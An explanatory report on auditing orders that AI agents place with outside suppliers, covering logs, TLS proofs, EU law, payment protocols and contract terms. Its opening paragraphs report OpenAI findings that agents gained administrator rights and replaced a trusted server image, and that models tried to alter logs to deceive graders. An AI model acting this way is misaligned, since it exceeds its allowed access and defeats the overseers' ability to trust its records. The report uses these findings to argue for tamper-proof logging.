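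OpenAI's report contains several findings of "no evidence". For example, the agents replaced a trusted software image on an internal server with one of their own, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had used it. The strength of this finding depends on which logs OpenAI searched, for what period, and whether the agents could have changed them. The agents had gained administrator rights on that server during the same days, so any log kept only there would be weak support for the finding.

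Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one credential for the internal server. A log that records only a shared credential can't show which agent acted, so the repair shops should give each agent its own credential. OpenAI also found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to deceive automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received, which supports keeping records where the agent can't write to them.

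### Proving what the server sent

A gateway's capture does not by itself prove what the supplier sent, because the buyer could have forged it. When a connection opens under TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections, the supplier's server signs part of the exchange to prove its identity to the buyer. The two sides also agree on shared secret keys. Each later message carries a code that shows only that it came from someone with those keys, so the buyer could compute a valid code for an answer the supplier never sent.

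TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a research design from 2020, close this gap by keeping part of the keys from the buyer during the call. They need a verifier, such as the auditor, but no change to the supplier's server. In outline, for a single order:

1. The buyer's gateway opens a connection to the supplier, and the verifier takes part in the background. Together they act as one TLS client. Each has a share of the session keys, and neither has the whole. The server sees an ordinary connection.
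2. The two jointly compute the encrypted request with a method that keeps each side's secrets from the other. The verifier doesn't learn the order or the buyer's credential.
3. The server sends its encrypted answer. The buyer commits to it, which means that it gives the verifier a value that fixes the answer without revealing it.
4. Only now does the verifier release its share of the keys. The buyer can read the answer, but it's too late to substitute another.
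5. The buyer reveals the parts it wants to use, such as the order number and the price, and proves that they belong to the answer it committed to. It can keep the rest hidden. With DECO it can also prove a statement about the answer, for instance that the price was below €90, without revealing the price.
6. The verifier can sign the result, together with the server's domain name and the time, for others to check.

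The joint computation uses a lot of resources, mainly bandwidth. For an upgrade planned for 2025, TLSNotary's developers expected the client to upload about 25 megabytes per connection, plus 10 megabytes for every kilobyte it sends and 40 kilobytes for every kilobyte it receives. Later versions may need less. Under the 2025 estimate, an order with a one-kilobyte request and a one-kilobyte answer would require uploading about 35 megabytes, which takes roughly six seconds at 50 megabits a second. The buyer's 1,000 orders would require 35 gigabytes if each had its own connection, about 75,000 times the size of 1,000 of Figuera's receipts.

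One proof each evening would use far less data. The buyer could fetch its list of the day's orders from the supplier with the verifier present. By the same estimate, a one-kilobyte request and a 100-kilobyte list would take about 39 megabytes. If the supplier later denied order 88120 or changed its quantity, the buyer could prove what the supplier's own server had listed that evening. The buyer couldn't prove the 10:04 answer afterwards, because the verifier has to take part while the connection is open.

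In a variant that avoids the joint computation during the call, the verifier relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy, and the buyer later proves what the copy contains. This is safe only if the buyer can't interfere with the traffic between the verifier and the supplier. TLSNotary's releases up to 2025 supported TLS 1.2 but not its successor, TLS 1.3, so they couldn't be used with servers that accepted only TLS 1.3.

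The supplier has reasons to doubt such a proof too. If the buyer and the verifier collude, they have all the keys and can forge a response, so the supplier has to trust the verifier. The buyer can also collect 20 proofs and show only the three that help it. Another problem is that servers often repeat what a customer has typed. If the buyer writes "free cancellation agreed" in the note field of an order, the supplier's server will send those words back in the order list. A TLS proof of that line would be genuine, so the verifier needs to see enough of the surrounding text to tell that the words are the buyer's note and not a promise from the supplier.

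Even a complete and genuine TLS proof shows only what the server sent, and a server can answer "Order 88120 created" without creating an order. With the proof, the supplier can't credibly deny its answer, and the buyer can compare that answer with the parcels and the bank statement. If an action leaves no trace outside the supplier's systems, such as deleting a delivery address, the buyer can prove only that the supplier claimed to have done it.

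## Contracts, law and payment terms that make providers cooperate

A supplier pays to store its records, and it pays again whenever a customer uses them to win a dispute. Storage is cheap, so whether the supplier wants the records depends largely on the disputes.

Suppose the buyer disputes ten orders of €84 each, and full records would show correctly who was at fault. Without the supplier's records, the buyer manages to prove three of its ten claims. The supplier then loses:

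| | With full records | Without records |
|---|---|---|
| Careful supplier, at fault in 1 of the 10 orders | €84 | €252 |
| Careless supplier, at fault in 6 of the 10 orders | €504 | €252 |

The figures are invented, but the rule is general. Ignoring storage costs, a supplier gains from keeping records if it is at fault in fewer disputes than it would lose without records. The buyer can therefore expect the least evidence from the suppliers it has most reason to audit.

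Even a careless supplier needs an order database to ship parts and invoices to satisfy the tax office, but it can edit that database or refuse to show it to a customer. Sello would require the supplier to publish signed receipts in a transparency log, which would remove both options. Figuera acknowledges that Sello has no adoption in 2026 and that services currently have no reason to use it. He says this could change with a legal mandate, payments that depend on receipts, or higher prices for services that issue them.

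### A legal mandate

Figuera suggests the EU AI Act as a possible mandate. Article 12 requires logging, and Article 26 requires organisations to keep the logs. He expects adoption to follow if the European Commission specifies a receipt format. But both articles impose duties only on the agent's side of the call.

In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Below, "developer" means that company, to avoid confusion with the provider of a service that an agent calls. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

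| Provision | Who has the duty | Does it reach the parts supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: the system can log events | Developer of a high-risk AI system | No |
| AI Act, Article 19: keep the logs | Developer of a high-risk AI system | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(6): keep the logs | Deployer of a high-risk AI system | No |
| AI Act, Article 25(4): written agreement on information and access | Developer of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers of tools and services | No, because ordering spare parts isn't a high-risk use |
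| DORA, Article 30: audit rights in contracts | Financial companies and their technology suppliers | No, because the buyer isn't a financial company |
| GDPR, Article 28: audit rights in contracts | Companies that have others process personal data for them | Probably not, because the supplier handles the data for its own purposes |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems. For any other high-risk agent, it leaves open whether a log entry must include the quantity ordered.

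Articles 19 and 26(6) require developers and deployers to keep these logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* omits this limit, but the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* includes it. If the repair shops' agent were high-risk, the shops would have to keep their gateway's log of 24 November until at least 24 May 2027. They would not have to obtain the supplier's log, and these articles would not require the supplier to keep one.

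High-risk systems are mainly those for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring or education, and those built into products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. An agent that orders brake discs is in neither group, but one that screened the repair shops' job applicants would be in the first.

Even for that agent, the duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

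Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty on the called service. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the developer of a high-risk system and any third party whose tools or services the system uses must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply with the Act. According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the regulation think tank CERRE, this covers any third party that supplies such tools or services.

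If the hiring agent calls an outside service that extracts qualifications from CVs, the agent's developer and that service would need an agreement, which the developer could use to ask for call records. But the paragraph doesn't list any records or set a retention period. It is also hard to apply to an agent that picks its tools while it works, because the developer can't sign agreements in advance without knowing which services the agent will find.

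The paragraph also exempts third parties that offer tools or services to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless what they offer is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages these developers to publish documentation instead. The exemption clearly covers a programmer who publishes an MCP server as a package. It is less clear whether it covers a company that runs such a package as a paid service, because the licence covers the code but not how the company handles each call, which an auditor needs records of.

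Two older EU laws grant stronger audit rights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Article 30 lists what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. All such contracts must provide for the return of the financial company's data if the supplier becomes insolvent. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the financial company, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents.

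The payment company in the example is probably subject to DORA, so it needs these rights against the firms that run its own systems. Those rights don't help the repair shops, which don't regulate the payment company and have no contract with it. But if a bank's agent relied on an outside service for a critical function, DORA would cover that service.

Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a contract when one company processes personal data on another's behalf. The processor must give its customer all the information needed to demonstrate compliance with the article, and must allow audits and inspections. It may bring in another processor only with the customer's authorisation, and must bind that processor to the same data-protection duties. A service that sends e-mails to the repair shops' customers would normally fall under this rule. The parts supplier uses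 the delivery details for its own orders and invoices, so it is responsible for the data in its own right rather than as the shops' processor. A branch address may not be personal data at all. If a delivery note names an employee, that employee can ask the supplier for a copy of their own data under Article 15, but the repair shops can't use this right to get the order log.

DORA and the GDPR influence providers through their customers. A bank may not buy a critical service without audit rights, so a provider that wants banks as customers has to grant them. A similar rule for companies whose agents place orders would put the same pressure on the parts supplier, but none of the six provisions contains such a rule.

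### What a log has to contain

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the standards' late preparation among the reasons that complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected. Two drafts cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. The European draft prEN 18229-1 was still "under approval" on 29 September. Zhao (2026) gives these dates in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, but did not have access to the text of either draft.

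Zhao's own proposal doesn't depend on the standards. It asks the company that makes a claim about an agent to specify four things before anyone examines the records. Suppose the parts supplier advertises that it logs every order. The same form works for a claim about a service:

| Element | Entry for the supplier's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Logging terms, version 2: one entry for each create_order request that the server answers |
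| Actions and period | Requests with the buyer's credential on 24 November 2026, from 7:00 to 15:00 Central European Time |
| Records and their writers | The supplier's log, the buyer's gateway log and the carrier's delivery records |
| Decision rule | What would support the claim, what would contradict it, and what would leave it undecidable |

Zhao sets strict rules for judging a claim that every action met a policy. A single authenticated exception contradicts the claim. Supporting it requires evidence that captures every action, including any that the audited party left out, and shows that each one conformed. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

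Seven gateway entries show an answer with an order number but have no counterpart in the supplier's export. If a parcel arrived under one of those numbers, it contradicts the claim, provided the export shows everything the log contained. Without such a parcel, the auditor has only the buyer's word that the server answered. Zhao proves the rule assuming an independent writer that is outside the audited party's control and records accurately. The buyer is outside the supplier's control, but the supplier may question the accuracy of its records because the buyer has an interest in the result.

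A buyer can't check a promise to delete delivery addresses after two years, so whether the provider kept it would probably remain undecidable. The buyer can learn this from the four elements before signing a contract. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they or their auditor can obtain it. The method still needs a practical test because the paper's worked case uses constructed records and no running agent.

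### Payment that depends on a signed statement

Figuera's second remedy is to pay a service only if it issues a receipt. He says this could be done through several agent payment protocols emerging in 2026, including Stripe's Machine Payments and Skyfire's KYAPay.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025, shows how a payment system can get a merchant to sign something. In the first version, a purchase with the user present works as follows, here for a single order from Branch 12:

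1. The purchasing manager asks the agent for a set of brake discs.
2. The agent asks the supplier for an offer.
3. The supplier returns a cart with the item, the price and an expiry time, and signs a hash of the contents.
4. The agent obtains a payment method from a wallet or similar service that holds the manager's cards.
5. The manager sees the cart on a screen that the agent doesn't control. If she approves, her device signs an approval that includes the hash of the cart.
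6. The supplier's payment company can pass evidence of the approval to the card network and the bank along with the charge.
7. If the manager later denies the purchase, the supplier can submit the signed cart and the approval as evidence.

The supplier signs because it may itself need the evidence AP2 provides. A cardholder can dispute a charge through the bank, and under the card networks' rules, which determine who bears the loss, a merchant that can't answer the complaint usually loses the money. The manager's approval includes the hash of the supplier's cart, so the supplier can't get the full proof without first signing its own offer.

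In an audit, the signed cart is mainly evidence of the contract in force. It can show that the supplier offered one axle set of two discs for €84, which an unsigned description can't prove. But the supplier signs it before payment, so it doesn't show whether the supplier created one order or two. To place 1,000 orders a day, the buyer's agent also needs a signed standing approval that limits what it may buy. AP2's first version defined this kind of approval, called a mandate, but focused on purchases made with the user present.

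A payment company could go further and hold the €84 until the supplier delivers a signed receipt for the completed order. It would then act as the third party that fair exchange requires, because the supplier couldn't take the money without handing over the receipt. The supplier would have a strong incentive to cooperate, since a receipt takes almost no effort to create and withholding it would mean losing €84. However, the supplier would get paid even if the receipt was false. The method also doesn't help with free calls such as get_quote.

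In the example, the payment company works for the supplier and has little reason to hold back its client's money. The buyer can get a similar effect without the payment company by persuading the supplier to invoice monthly instead of charging immediately. The contract could state that payment for an order isn't due until the supplier produces a receipt.

### A higher price for services with records

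The third remedy relies on buyers who value receipts enough to pay for them. Suppose a buyer places 1,000 orders a day at €84 each and disputes ten of them, and good records would let it recover a quarter of the disputed money, which it now loses. It would gain €210 a day, so it could pay up to 21 cents more per order, or 0.25% of the price. That would more than cover the supplier's computing and storage, but perhaps not the extra disputes a careless supplier would lose. The premium therefore appeals most to careful suppliers, and a buyer could reasonably treat an offer of receipts as a sign that the supplier is careful.

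The buyer's agent has no standard way to act on that sign, because an MCP tool definition has no field for receipts. A supplier can advertise them only in prose or in a custom field. A dishonest supplier can make the same claim, so the agent would have to check for actual receipts after the first order.

There is some evidence of demand for checkable logs in a neighbouring market, that of companies selling agents. Kuan, who wrote the logging package halo-record, told Help Net Security that these companies adopt such logs "because it closes deals". He added that the AI standard AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging and that insurers have begun to ask similar questions. But Kuan hopes to sell a related service, and he describes his early adopters as mostly engineers and security researchers trying the package out. The companies he has in mind also have customers who question them about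 their agents. A tool or API provider would feel this pressure only if its own customers passed it on.

### Terms a buyer should ask for

A contract is the remedy the buyer can use now. It should start by naming the company responsible for each agent, because the technical protocols don't settle who that is. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that the protocols can establish an agent's technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person. Two companies that already do business together can write the same link into their contract.

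The terms below are plain-language drafts. A lawyer would have to adapt them to the applicable law.

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Parties | Requests made with the buyer's credential count as the buyer's until it reports the credential stolen. |
| Record fields | For every create_order request, including refused ones, the supplier records the time of arrival in UTC, the credential, the trace and span identifiers, the inputs, the hash of the description in force, the answer, the order number and the amount charged. |
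| Retention | The supplier keeps these records for three years. If the buyer disputes an order in writing, the supplier keeps the records of that order until the dispute ends. It deletes delivery addresses after two years unless a dispute requires them. |
| Export | By the fifth working day of each month, the supplier delivers the previous month's entries as JSON, one entry per line, with the number of entries and a signed hash of the file. |
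| Changed descriptions | The supplier gives 14 days' notice before it changes a tool description or its terms of use. It signs the new text and states when it takes effect. Earlier orders stay under the earlier text. |
| Subcontractors | The supplier names every company that carries out part of an order, passes the trace identifier on to it and requires equivalent records from it. |
| Inspection | Once a year, and whenever more than 0.1% of a month's entries are missing, an independent auditor may examine the supplier's logs and order database. |
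| Missing records | If the buyer's log contains an answer with an order number and the supplier can't produce its own entry within ten working days, the buyer's entry counts as correct unless the supplier proves otherwise. |

The contract has to explicitly require the supplier to log each call's inputs, because a general duty to log calls may not cover them. Zhao notes that a September 2026 draft from an IETF working group on agent identity sets seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient of an e-mail. A supplier that did the same could log a create_order call without the quantity.

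Three years is a placeholder. The period should outlast the time in which either company can sue, which varies between countries. The AI Act's minimum of six months would usually be too short.

Monthly exports of the supplier's log are better than a right to request records during a dispute. The buyer can match the export against its own log while staff at both companies still remember what happened, and it already has a copy if the supplier becomes insolvent. The supplier also has to commit to its entries before it knows which orders the buyer will question.

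The last term makes keeping records the cheaper choice even for a careless supplier. Under the figures at the start of this section, such a supplier lost €252 without records and €504 with them. If every missing record counts in the buyer's favour, a supplier without records loses all ten disputes, or €840.

The same term gives the buyer a reason to invent entries, so it should apply only to entries whose hashes the buyer sent to an outside witness before the dispute began. In the example, it would cover the two disputed orders missing from the supplier's export. The agent's limit is €90 per order, so at most €180 would be at stake, unless the supplier found other evidence.

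The supplier will probably ask for equivalent duties in return, which is fair because the buyer could otherwise lose its gateway log when the log would help the supplier. The supplier might also ask to see the manager's standing approval if the buyer claims an order exceeded the agent's authority.

### What providers object to, and what a buyer can answer

A supplier may object that its logs contain trade secrets. The fields in the draft are mostly data the buyer sent or received, so a monthly export should reveal little about the supplier's business. An inspection is more sensitive, because the order database may show stock levels, margins and other customers' prices. The auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and report only findings about the buyer's orders. Article 25 of the AI Act protects trade secrets when a company has to help a new developer of a high-risk system. That protection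 refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention the agreements under paragraph 4, so those agreements should include their own confidentiality term.

Limiting an export to the buyer's credential protects other customers' privacy, but inspections are harder to limit because a search of only the buyer's entries would miss an order that the supplier had moved to another customer's account. The supplier could let the auditor run agreed searches across the whole database at the supplier's premises and take away only the results. DORA similarly lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights.

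Storage costs little. At two kilobytes per entry, the buyer's 1,000 calls a day would fill about 500 megabytes in 250 working days. But staff time could be a burden. If the supplier had 500 such customers and spent an hour on each customer's monthly export, it would need 6,000 hours a year, the work of three or four people. An automatic download would remove most of that work. The buyer could offer to pay for any inspection in which the auditor finds no breach.

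Bargaining power is the hardest problem. The repair shops in the example spend about €21 million a year (€84,000 on each of 250 working days), so the supplier has good reason to listen to them. A single garage that places three orders a day spends about €63,000 a year and will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

Standard terms could help the garage if they came from someone with more bargaining power. The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office publish voluntary model terms for contracts between developers and their suppliers, but these would cover only high-risk systems. A trade association could negotiate one set of terms for all its members, and the supplier would then have to build the export only once.

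If that fails, the garage should ask for the terms that are easiest for the supplier to meet: storing the trace identifier, adding the description's hash to each answer and letting the garage download its own orders. The garage can also pay with a card that allows charges to be disputed, because the supplier then needs good records to keep its money.
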